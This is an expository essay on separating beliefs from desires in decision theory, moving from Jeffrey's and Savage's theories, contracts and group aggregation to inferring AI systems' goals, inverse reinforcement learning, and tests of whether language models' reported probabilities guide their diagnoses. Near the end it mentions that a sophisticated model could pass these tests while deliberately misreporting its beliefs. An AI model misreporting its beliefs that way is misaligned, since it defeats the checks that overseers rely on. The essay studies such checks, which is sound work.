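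A critic might also say that an undefined belief relation has no content unless it makes a difference to behaviour. Joyce's coherence condition partly answers this objection, because it requires the confidence ranking to agree with every comparison of likelihood that the agent's preferences determine. For the other comparisons, realists can point to what surprises the agent and what she infers. For example, if she expects to keep her job, she will probably expect to be working in the same office next year.

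It is harder to show that a difference in belief would eventually affect her bets. Suppose the woman buys insurance that makes money equally useful to her whether she keeps her job (A) or loses it (B). On the first pair, her probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the gain from winning the larger sum in B falls from 2 to 1, so she will prefer to bet on A by 0.6 to 0.4. On the second pair, her probabilities are 3/7 and 4/7, and we can say that the insurance halves the gain in B from 1 to 1/2, so she will prefer to bet on A by 3/7 to 2/7. The two ratios are the same, so her new bets fit both pairs. To choose the first pair, we have to judge from her circumstances that the insurance has made money equally useful in both states.

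The most difficult task for a realist is to say what makes a state of someone's brain a degree of belief. Elliott suggests that degrees of belief are probably patterns of connection between neurons, which we identify by how they normally relate to evidence and behaviour. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) appeals instead to people's dispositions to form mental representations. Representation theorems may still be useful, and *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality* (Elliott 2015) defends the idea that they can help explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. But if a belief is just something that changes with evidence and combines with desire to produce preferences, the probability functions in two equivalent pairs both fit that description.

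We could make the account more specific by asking what stays the same when only a person's tastes change. Suppose the agent in the weather example comes to like rain, so that rain is now worth 1 to her and dry weather −1.5. Her probability for rain stays at 0.6. If we redescribe her with *c* = 0.5 before and after the change, her probability for rain rises from 0.3 to 0.9, although she has learned nothing about the weather. Her preferences alone don't exclude this description, and we could keep the probability at 0.3 by changing *c* to −0.5 when her tastes change. But suppose we found one state in her brain that changed with weather reports and another that changed with her tastes, and each could change without the other. Her original probabilities and utilities would then describe two working parts of her mind, while the 0.3 would only be a number we had calculated from both. If her brain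 had no such parts, the inseparability view might be right about her, even if it was wrong about other people.

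## Where the choice between equivalent pairs matters

We can predict a person's choices among options she has already ranked without knowing how her brain works. Every equivalent pair of beliefs and desires fits her ranking, so any of them gives the same predictions. According to Tsakas, some early theorists thought this was reason enough not to worry about identifying beliefs.

But we also give people evidence, ask them for forecasts, offer them contracts, combine their preferences with other people's, and try to change their minds. If equivalent pairs had the same consequences in all these cases, it would be hard to see why it matters which pair is true of a person.

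### Learning from evidence

Suppose two agents have the same preference ranking but different pairs, and both learn that E is true. Each conditions on E by ruling out every possibility in which E is false and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. In Jeffrey's theory, X is now as desirable to each agent as "X and E" was before. They ranked all these conjunctions in the same order before learning E, so they still share a ranking afterwards.

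Their probabilities still differ. If X is a way for E to be true, dividing the formula for P′(X) by the formula for P′(E) gives

P′(X|E) = P(X|E) × (1 + c·des(X)) / (1 + c·des(E))

We can check this with Eve's paper. If we set the average desirability at 0, rejection, revision and acceptance are worth −1/2, 0 and 1/2 on her first pair, and c = 1 gives the second pair. On the first pair, the news that the journal hasn't accepted her paper has desirability −1/4, and her probability for rejection given this news is 1/2. On the second pair, that probability is therefore 1/2 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3, as we found before.

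More evidence won't make the agents' preferences differ either. If we reset the scale so that E has desirability 0, their new pairs are related by the original formula, with c/(1 + c·des(E)) in place of c, so the pairs are still equivalent. The same argument applies to whatever the agents learn next.

In Savage's theory, the corresponding result for any state s in E and any prize *x* is

Q(s|E) × *v*(*x*, s) = [P(E)/Q(E)] × P(s|E) × *u*(*x*)

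The fraction P(E)/Q(E) is the same for every state and prize, so it multiplies every act's expected utility by the same positive number, and the ranking of acts is the same on both pairs. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, extends the proof to evidence that merely makes some states more likely, such as the result of a medical test. The extended proof requires both agents to agree on how likely each result is in each state.

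These proofs support the inseparability view. Someone could respond correctly to evidence all her life without her choices ever showing which pair of beliefs and desires she had. A record of how often the evidence arrived might help decide between the pairs, as it did with the investor's forecasts, but only if the evidence arrived as often as she expected.

### Knowing what causes what

In Demski's example of the two paths, the traveller's choice was evidence about which world she was in on some pairs but not on the original one. Suppose we require her choice and the world to be independent, because taking the left path can't put a golden city at the end of it. All four combinations of path and world had a probability of 0.25 on the original pair, so after the transformation they are independent only if

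(1 + c)(1 + 0.5c) = (1 − c)(1 − 0.5c)

The left side of the equation is the product of the factors for going left in Left World and right in Right World, and the right side is the product of the factors for the other two combinations. Expanding both sides leaves 3c = 0, so c must be 0 and the original pair is the only one that satisfies the requirement.

However, the requirement is partly a claim about her beliefs. Even if her choice has no influence on the world, she may not regard the two as independent. Broome discusses a case in which you and your twin must each act nicely or nastily. You get 5 each if you are both nice and 1 each if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Neither of you can influence the other, but you think so alike that your being nice is evidence that your twin will be nice too. The traveller's choice could likewise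 be evidence about the world if something she half noticed on the road, such as the bandits' tracks, affected which path she felt like taking.

To get independence, we have to add that she believes no such link exists. Realists can use this belief to identify her other beliefs. A defender of the inseparability view will reply that this belief is also in dispute.

Which pair is the agent's matters more if causal decision theorists are right about how to choose, because their rule can give different advice on equivalent pairs. They weight each outcome by the probability of the state itself, whereas Jeffrey weights it by the probability of the state given the act. For example, they think you should be nasty to your twin, because you will get more that way whatever she does.

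For example, suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and the traveller is equally likely to take either path in each of them. The left path is worth 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9 in the three worlds, and the right path is worth −0.5, −0.5 and 0.9. Both rules value the left path at 0.033 and the right path at −0.033, so both favour the left. On the equivalent pair with c = 0.8, Jeffrey's rule still favours the left path, but the causal rule favours the right, which it values at −0.38 compared with −0.83 for the left. So under the causal rule, whether the traveller should go left depends on which pair describes her beliefs and desires.

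Realists could look for an answer in the odds she gives a stranger who wants to know which world they are in and has no stake in her journey. If she gives the same odds before and after choosing a path, that is evidence for the original pair.

### Forecasts and contracts

Someone who asks for advice usually wants to combine the adviser's beliefs with her own desires. In Tsakas's example, an investor consults a property expert about future house prices. She wants to decide what to do with her own money, so knowing only how the expert would bet doesn't help her.

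If the expert would need money more after a crash, his bets would exaggerate how likely he thinks a crash is, just as the farmer's ticket prices did for drought. The product of the expert's probability and utility is enough for his own decisions, but she needs his probability separately because her utilities are different.

This favours realists, who think the expert has a belief she can ask about. She could also record many of his forecasts and check whether the events he called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. That would show whether his stated probabilities were more accurate than the ones inferred from his bets, and so which to rely on. It wouldn't prove that he believed them, since people can believe the less accurate of two figures.

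Employers face a similar problem when they offer incentives. Grant and Karni (2005), in *Why Does It Matter That Beliefs and Valuations Be Correctly Represented?*, show that a contract based on the wrong pair can lead an employee to do something the employer doesn't want. In the 2002 version, they use the example of a concert producer who hires an advertising agent. The agent can run a narrow campaign or a wide one. Both the producer and the agent think that the narrow campaign makes high, moderate and low demand equally likely, and that the wide one rules out low demand and makes high and moderate demand equally likely.

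The agent envies the producer, so his pay is worth more to him when she earns less. She doesn't know this, and when she infers his probabilities from his bets, she assumes that money is worth the same to him whatever the demand.

| Demand | Producer's revenue | Agent's probability with the narrow campaign | Worth of his pay, compared with high demand | Probability inferred from his bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
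| High | $200 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | $100 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Low | $30 | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Apart from the envy, the agent's utility for money is its square root. The work lowers his utility by 1 for the narrow campaign and by 3 for the wide one. The producer wants the wide campaign but can't see which one he runs. She offers him $16 if demand is moderate or high and nothing if it is low. On her figures, this is just enough to persuade him, because his expected utility is 4 − 3 = 1 from the wide campaign and 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 from the narrow one.

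In fact, the narrow campaign is worth 1/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 6 − 1, or about 2.3, to the agent, and the wide one is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 6 − 3 = 2, so he runs the narrow campaign. The producer thought the agent saw a 1/2 chance of losing his pay with that campaign, but he thinks the chance is only 1/3. She expected a profit of $134 but can now expect only about $99. If she had paid him $1 to run the narrow campaign, she could have expected $109.

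Correct probabilities wouldn't be enough to prevent this kind of mistake. In Grant and Karni's other case, the agent's envy adds 1 to his utility if demand is moderate and 2 if it is low, whatever he earns. Because this shift, *k*(s), depends only on the state, his bets reveal his beliefs correctly. The producer calculates that $36 will persuade him to run the wide campaign, but under that contract the wide campaign is worth 3.5 to him and the narrow one is worth 4. The wide campaign is worth less because it rules out low demand, the state in which his envy adds the most utility.

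Grant and Karni conclude that separating beliefs from desires is unnecessary for individual decisions but matters for contracts. Their examples support realism less than they support the view that richer choices can separate beliefs from desires. The producer's description of the agent fitted all his bets but not his choices between campaigns. If she could have watched him choose campaigns under several contracts, she would have discovered her mistake without asking what he believed.

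Karni's 2007 paper describes a contract that works until new information arrives. A boat owner wants her skipper to train his crew hard for a race between three boats. She thinks hard training raises their chance of winning from 1/4 to 2/3, while he thinks the increase is from about 0.07 to 0.3. His pay is worth four times as much to him if he wins as if he comes second, and about 1.7 times as much after light training as after hard training. Karni chose the numbers so that these effects exactly hide the difference in beliefs. The owner's first contract therefore works even though she wrongly assumes that the skipper shares her probabilities.

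Then one of the other boats withdraws. By Bayes' rule, the owner now thinks hard training raises the chance of winning from 3/7 to 4/5, and the skipper thinks it raises it from about 0.16 to 0.5. The owner writes a new contract that should be just enough to make him train hard. But under that contract light training is worth 16.59 to him and hard training 16.47, so he accepts it and trains lightly.

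This is consistent with the proof that learning preserves equivalence in Savage's theory, because the skipper can influence the result of the race. The news therefore rescales the value of each kind of training by a different amount, and the two descriptions of him lead to different predictions. The owner's description could still fit if the news also changed how much the skipper valued his pay after each kind of training. Karni excludes this by assuming that news changes only an agent's probabilities. The skipper's choice therefore identifies his beliefs only if we know that the news did not change his desires.

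### Deciding for a group

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining people's preferences. He assumed that each person's ranking and the group's ranking satisfy expected utility theory. He also assumed the Pareto condition, under which the group prefers A to B if at least one member does and nobody prefers B to A, and ranks them equally if everyone does. It follows that the group's utility function is a sum of its members' utility functions.

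Harsanyi assumed that everyone knew the same objective probabilities. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when people's beliefs differ, and traced the problem to what he called spurious unanimity. For example, one resident may support a new bridge because she wants tourists and thinks it will bring them, while another supports it because he wants quiet and thinks it will keep them away. Both support the bridge even though at least one of them is wrong about what it will do.

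Some theorists respond that a group should respect its members' desires but needn't respect their beliefs. On this approach, the Pareto condition applies to final outcomes but not to uncertain prospects such as building a bridge. Broome replies that preferences about outcomes depend on beliefs too, as in his example of the swim. Jeffrey's theory has no final outcomes, so it is useful for testing whether Harsanyi's theorem requires them.

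Broome finds that part of the theorem survives. Under a weak assumption about how much people's preferences differ, the group's product of probability and desirability is always a weighted sum of its members' products. In the picture of propositions as arrows, the heights of the group's arrows are weighted sums of the heights of its members' arrows. But desirability is height divided by width, and the widths are probabilities. The group's desirability is therefore a sum of its members' desirabilities only if we can choose equivalent pairs for the group and each member that all have the same probability function.

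To guarantee this, Broome needs more than unbounded preferences. He also assumes that for any proposition, however good or bad for one person, there is another that is equally good or bad for her and neutral for everyone else. He finds this implausible, because nuclear war is near the bottom of most people's rankings, and it is hard to think of anything as bad for one person that nobody else would mind. He had expected the theorem to be easier to prove in Jeffrey's theory, which offers more utility functions to choose from, but the extra freedom made it harder.

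One of Broome's counterexamples shows how much can depend on the choice of pairs. In one version, Nadia cares only about whether a park opens, and Omar cares only about whether a library opens. On their original pairs, they both give each opening an even chance and think the two are independent. Each assigns desirability 1 to getting what they want and −1 to not getting it. If we average their probabilities and their desirabilities, the park and the library are each worth 0.5 to the group.

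We can also describe Nadia with c = 0.5, which makes her more confident that the park will open, and Omar with c = −0.5, which makes him less confident about the library. Neither person's ranking changes. But if we separately average their probabilities and their desirabilities for each of the four possible combinations of openings, the library is worth about 0.89 to the group and the park 0.53. Reversing the signs of c would favour the park instead. Averaging beliefs and desires separately therefore requires choosing which pairs to use, and Nadia's and Omar's preferences don't determine that choice.

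Demski suggested adding people's arrows together instead. He said he believed this would work but hadn't worked it out in detail. The result of adding arrows also depends on which pairs we use. Averaging Nadia's and Omar's original arrows makes the park and the library equally desirable, whereas averaging their new ones gives the group's ranking in Broome's counterexample, with the library worth 0.67 and the park 0.4.

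Adding arrows can also break the Pareto condition. The following two people both prefer A to B.

| | Probability of A | Desirability of A | Probability of B | Desirability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Second person | 0.4 | −1 | 0.1 | −2 |

If we add their arrows, A's desirability is (0.3 − 0.4)/0.5 = −0.2 and B's is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.2, so the group prefers B. This can't happen if they agree about how likely A and B are, because each person's desirabilities then get the same weight for both. Demski's conjecture therefore needs some restriction of this kind. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) prove in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* that, under certain conditions, respecting unanimity leads to weighted averaging when each ranking comes from a single linear function. But desirability is a quotient of two such functions, so their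 result doesn't cover it.

Savage's theory offers an easier compromise. For each prize in each state, we can add up everyone's products of probability and utility. The totals give a ranking of acts that satisfies the Pareto condition, and we can represent this ranking with any probability function by adjusting the utilities to match. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory*, starts from the result that no compromise exists if people's probabilities or utilities are different enough. That result depends on the group's utility function being state-independent. But allowing state-dependence doesn't help much if the probabilities have to be real beliefs. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* shows that a compromise between two people is then possible only under very restrictive conditions.

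The inseparability view is therefore attractive for a group that only has to act, but less so if the group has to publish a forecast or decide whether its members agree for good reasons. In the bridge case, we could ask each resident how many tourists they expect. Realists would take different answers as evidence that the residents' agreement was spurious, but on the inseparability view there may be no fact about whether it was.

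### Changing a belief or a desire

We might also want to correct someone's belief without changing her desires, or the reverse. The same correction can have opposite effects on equivalent pairs, as the weather example shows. Suppose its numbers describe a picnic tomorrow, and staying at home has a desirability of 0 whatever the weather. In the first pair, the agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 if she goes, and the picnic has a desirability of −1 if it rains and 1.5 if it stays dry. In the second, that probability is 0.3, and the desirabilities are −2 and about 0.86. The picnic's average desirability is 0 in both pairs, so she is indifferent between going and staying at home.

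Suppose we set her probability of rain to 0.5 and keep her desires the same. On the first pair, the picnic is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, so she goes. On the second, it is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.86, or about −0.57, so she stays at home. The change makes her think rain is less likely if she starts with the first pair, and more likely if she starts with the second.

The same thing can happen if we change a desire. If we set the desirability of a rainy picnic to −1.5, the picnic is worth −0.3 on the first pair and 0.15 on the second. She would stay at home in the first case because she now minds rain more than before, and go in the second because she minds it less.

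Some changes have the same effect on both pairs. If she halves her dislike of a rainy picnic, the picnic is worth 0.3 on either pair. New evidence also leads to the same preference on both. Suppose she reads a forecast that was two thirds as likely to appear before rain as before dry weather. Her probability of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.5 on the first pair and from 0.3 to about 0.22 on the second, and on both pairs the picnic is worth more than staying at home. We don't need to know which pair is hers if we only want to give her evidence, but we do if we want to set one of her beliefs or desires to a particular value.

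We could test which pair is hers with a forecaster she trusts. If he tells her there is a 50% chance of rain and she adopts his figure, she will go on the picnic under the first pair and stay at home under the second. This would favour realists, because the two pairs would predict different behaviour. But like the proxy method, the test assumes that she accepts the stated odds, and that hearing them doesn't change how much she minds the rain. To check this directly, we would need to change only the brain state that tracks the weather, if there is one, and see whether she went on the picnic.

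## What can be inferred about the goals of AI systems

Suppose an AI model reads patients' records and declares a patient ill whenever the evidence supports a probability above 20% that she has a particular illness. Perhaps the model has accurate beliefs but is cautious, treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness, declaring her healthy has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and declaring her ill has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Above 20%, declaring her ill has the lower expected loss.

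The model may instead be alarmist, with odds of illness four times as high as the evidence supports. It treats the two errors as equally bad, so it classifies a patient as ill whenever its probability of illness is above 50%. When the evidence supports a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the alarmist model's odds are 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. When the evidence supports 30%, its probability is about 63%.

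The cautious model and the alarmist model give every patient the same diagnosis because, as in the reweighting argument, multiplying the odds of illness by four and dividing the disutility of missing it by four changes no decision. The difference between the models still matters to a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients are ill, and to a developer who wants fewer false alarms and must decide whether to correct the model's probabilities or its utilities.

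We can't infer both how a model weighs its errors and how it distorts the odds from a single threshold. If we assume its beliefs are accurate, the threshold implies that the model weighs a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. If we assume it weighs both errors equally, the threshold implies that it inflates the odds fourfold. Most methods for inferring the goals or beliefs of AI systems likewise assume one to recover the other.

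### Assuming the goal to recover the beliefs

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that we can instruct to pursue many different goals. Its environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The paper proves that if the agent is competent enough, we can work out a world model from its choices alone.

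In their example, a maintenance robot has to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Since either will do, a competent robot chooses whichever is more likely to succeed. If it goes to look for an engineer, we learn that this is more likely to succeed than the repair. By changing the two alternatives, we can narrow down the probability of any step, much as Savage narrowed down the probability of rain by comparing it with sets of small events.

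The precision of the result depends on how competent the agent is. Suppose it can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If an action leads to some state with probability P, our estimate will be wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P is 1/2 and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If it does this well on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. But if the agent pursues only goals it has to achieve in the next step, we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its choices, even if it is the best possible agent for those goals.

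Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The recovered world models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Savage needs a complete ranking of acts that satisfies his axioms, and Richens and colleagues point out that most current AI systems don't satisfy them. Richens and colleagues' own method needs only the agent's choices and a minimum rate of success. They describe Savage's theorem as giving an agent a unique utility function and unique beliefs, but this is true only if each prize is worth the same in every state. Their method relies on a similar condition, because success has to count the same for the robot whether it comes from the repair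 or from the search. They try to guarantee this by choosing the robot's goal themselves.

Suppose training doesn't quite succeed and leaves the robot with a preference for finding engineers. It searches for one even when the repair has a 70% chance of success and the search only 50%. The theorem still holds, because it is about the real environment. We can measure how often the robot succeeds there, and its hidden preference will show up as a lower success rate.

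However, the robot's beliefs may differ from an accurate model of its environment. To recover its beliefs, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the robot is competent by the standards of its own world model rather than those of the real world. The same procedure then yields the robot's model. But the hidden preference now causes a worse error, because we would wrongly conclude that the robot thinks the search is more likely to succeed. So we can trust the recovered beliefs only as far as we can trust that the robot wants what we told it to want.

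Sometimes we can be fairly sure what an agent wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences and beliefs from sequences of choices. One study it describes infers what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The study assumes that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing is worth 0, and it restricts the form the server's beliefs can take. It is easier to accept that a professional wants to win than that a language model wants whatever its instructions specify.

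### Assuming the beliefs to recover the goal

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a system learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the attempt to recover the reward function from an agent's choices. Researchers usually assume that both they and the agent know how actions change the environment.

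Many reward functions fit the same choices. Suppose a courier robot always takes the bus from the depot to an office instead of walking to a park. It may get a reward of 10 for reaching the office. If it discounts rewards by 10% for each step it has to wait, that reward is worth 9 when it boards the bus. Or it may get a reward of 9 for boarding the bus and nothing for reaching the office. It would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell from them whether it wants to reach the office or ride the bus.

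The general rule is that we can choose any number *h* for each state and replace the reward *r* with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected *h* of the next state) − h(s)

where β is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in this case. The example sets *h* to 10 for the office and to 0 everywhere else. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always. They prove that these replacements are the only reward functions that fit such an agent's choices in a single known environment. Since we can choose one number for each state, an environment with a thousand states leaves a thousand numbers open.

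This ambiguity between means and ends is separate from the one between beliefs and desires, because it remains even when we know exactly what the agent believes. But we can often remove it by changing the environment. Suppose the bus now goes to the park and the office is within walking distance. A robot that wants to reach the office will walk, and one that wants to ride the bus will take it. Cao and colleagues prove that choices in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function except for an added constant. Choices made with two different discount factors can do the same.

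Rerouting a bus away from the office can test whether a robot rides it to get to work or because it likes buses, but only if the robot knows about the change. A robot that wants to reach the office but hasn't been told about the new route will still board the bus, and we might conclude that it likes buses. To interpret the result, we therefore already need to know what the robot believes about the route.

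According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually supply this knowledge by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Without such assumptions, there are far too many unknowns to work out from choices alone. For an environment with ten states and three actions, their way of counting gives 321 unknown numbers for the agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while the agent's choices supply only 20 known numbers.

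The ambiguity matters less if we only want a system to copy what it has seen. Rawat and Rust note that we can fit an agent's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This amounts to assuming that the courier robot likes buses, and it reproduces the robot's behaviour as long as the bus route stays the same. To predict what the robot will do on a new route, we need the right reward function, or at least a prediction that is the same for all the reward functions that fit. Rawat and Rust report that some such predictions exist.

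Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate an agent's rewards and beliefs together, and allow its beliefs about its environment to be wrong. They look for the rewards, beliefs and real probabilities that together make the observed behaviour most likely. Each of these has to follow a formula with adjustable parameters, which can rule out many of the pairs of rewards and beliefs that would produce the same behaviour. Whether the formulas rule out the wrong pairs depends on whether the formulas are right. If we allowed the diagnostic model any cost ratio and any inflation of the odds, we could still infer from its threshold only how the two combine.

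### Predicting behaviour in new environments

Developers usually want to know how an AI system will behave in new situations, and predicting this may require knowing what the system really wants. Equivalent pairs of beliefs and desires agree only about the options the system has already ranked, so they can give different predictions about new ones.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far we can predict a system from its behaviour under favourable assumptions. They assume that the system maximizes expected utility, that we can observe its utility, and that it has a causal model of the world, which it can use to predict what would happen if something changed. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the environment where we have observed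 it.

In their medical example, a system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of patients have healthy blood pressure. B cures all of them and A cures half. Each treatment cures a third of the other patients. Suppose the hospital starts giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. We want to know which treatment the system will then think is better.

Nothing changes for the two fifths of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. B cures half of them whom A would not, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. But we can't tell from the system's past behaviour what it expects the second drug to do for the other three fifths. It may think that B would now cure all of them and A none, or the reverse, which could raise or lower B's advantage by up to 60 points. The system may therefore expect B's overall cure rate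 to be as much as 80 points higher than A's, or as much as 40 points lower.

Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit everything observed so far equally well but differ on which treatment would be better once everyone takes the second drug. In one, A would cure 20% of patients and B 80%; in the other, A would cure 80% and B 40%. We can rule out a treatment only if it does so much worse among patients unaffected by the change that results among the rest couldn't make up the difference. For example, suppose four fifths of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and they contributed 0.3 to B's average advantage across all patients. The remaining fifth could reduce this advantage by at most 0.2, so we could be sure that the system wouldn't choose A.

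The bounds widen as the assumptions weaken. Suppose the system has its own idea of recovery, which agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers by our measure. It could then expect A to do better than B by as much as 0.64, or B to do better than A by as much as 0.82. If we know nothing about how its idea of recovery relates to ours, its past behaviour rules out neither treatment. The same is true if we tell a system that something about its patients has changed but not how, even if we know its utility exactly.

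So deciding between the cautious and alarmist accounts of the diagnostic model is only part of the problem. Even if we knew how the model weighed its errors and what it believed about every patient so far, we might not know what it would expect of patients taking a new drug. Watching a grounded system in more environments narrows the bounds, because each environment rules out some of the causal models the system might have.

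### Testing the probabilities that a model reports

We can also ask a language model for its probabilities, but its answer may have nothing to do with how it makes decisions. We can't check this by testing whether the answer is accurate, because models, like people, can have inaccurate beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions, whatever the model's desires are.

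Researchers asked AI models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and separately asked them to diagnose the same patient. The models could declare the patient ill, declare her healthy, or decline to decide. Each question went into a new conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the other. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the cases of fever and crying in children came from probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. There were 200 cases for each condition, and each AI model answered five times per case.

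The independence test checks whether a model's diagnoses contain information about patients that its reported probabilities leave out. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill, so its reports are accurate. It diagnoses 40 patients as ill, of whom 21 are ill, and 60 as healthy, of whom 9 are ill. These diagnoses pick out the ill patients much better than chance, so the model must have used information that its reports left out. How it weighs missed illnesses against false alarms can't explain this, because a model that gave all 100 patients the same probability would have no reason to diagnose them differently, except at random.

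The monotonicity test checks whether a model's decisions change in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises. For example, the model shouldn't declare more patients ill when its reports rise from 10% to 50% and then fewer when they rise from 50% to 90%. Yamin and colleagues fail a model only if no way of valuing the three options would make its pattern of decisions consistent. They don't assume that declaring a patient ill is better when she is ill. They also allow for some randomness, so the model doesn't have to choose the best option every time.

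Both tests allow the model's utility to depend on its decision and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the evidence in her record. Without this restriction, any behaviour would pass. For example, we could assign the model a utility of 1 for whatever diagnosis it gives each record, and 0 for any other. This would fit all its diagnoses even if it had no beliefs about illness. Less extremely, a model might assign a greater loss to missing a case when the record mentions chest pain. If chest pain is also a sign of illness, its diagnoses could look just like those of a model that assigns these patients a higher probability of illness. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation could distinguish the two models, and choose to count the effect of chest pain as part of the model's belief. This is a convention for separating belief from desire, like Savage's use of constant prizes.

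They tested GPT-5 Thinking at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. These models came out between January and August 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

Every model failed the independence test on every condition. To see how much the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted which patients were ill, first from the reported probabilities alone and then from the probabilities and the diagnoses together. Adding the diagnoses reduced the average squared error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning. The reductions were largest for heart disease, at 16% on average. The averages for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 were too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

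The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the sixteen combinations of model and condition, the decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues conclude that reported probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of what guides the strongest models' decisions.

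They also checked whether the reports were consistent with one another, using the rule we applied to the investor's forecasts, that a probability should equal its expected value after new information. The models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well on this one.

But even if the diagnostic model passed both tests perfectly, we wouldn't know whether it was cautious or alarmist. Suppose we multiplied the odds in every report by four. Patients who shared a report would still share one, so the diagnoses would still add no information. The reports would also stay in the same order, which is all the monotonicity test uses when there are only two possible states. The new reports would therefore pass too. The tests can show that a model's reports leave something out, but not that the reported numbers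 are right. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests capture everything we can check from reports and decisions alone if we assume nothing about the model's goals. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Working out what a model's errors cost it

If we accept a model's reported probabilities, we can use them to estimate how it weighs its errors. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do this for the same four conditions and the same models. They find the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and declining to decide that best explain a model's decisions, given its reports. Only the ratios between these penalties affect the decisions.

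If the diagnostic model reports a 20% chance of illness for patients at its threshold, the estimate from this method will be that the model treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it reports 50% for the same patients, the estimated ratio will be one to one. The estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the reports. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that changed the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical estimated ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a model that always overstated the odds would bias the estimate in one direction.

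Each model was also asked to state its own costs. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were best under each of three sets of costs: those the model stated, those estimated from its decisions, and those estimated again after the prompt included an accurate probability for each patient.

| Model | Stated costs | Estimated costs | Estimated costs, with accurate probabilities in the prompt |
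|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The estimated costs explain the decisions much better than the models' descriptions of themselves do, except for Llama 4 Scout, where the difference is small. This is partly because Yamin and colleagues chose the costs to fit these decisions. Some models also almost always declined to decide when the prompt included no probability, and a low cost for declining is enough to explain that. A model's decisions can therefore mostly match its estimated costs even if the model doesn't weigh missed cases against false alarms very carefully.

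### Changing beliefs and costs separately

If a model's beliefs and goals are separate, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this with two kinds of prompt. One was meant to change only the model's goals, by telling it how serious each error was. The other was meant to change only its beliefs, by giving it an accurate probability of illness for each patient. For each prompt, they calculated how much the decisions should improve if it worked as intended, and compared this with the actual improvement.

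The prompts about costs had roughly the intended effect. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. The models' cost ratios usually moved towards the ones in the prompt, but some stopped short, some went too far, and some moved the wrong way. When Yamin and colleagues based the predictions on costs estimated from the new decisions instead of the costs in the prompt, still assuming that beliefs hadn't changed, the correlation rose to 0.91.

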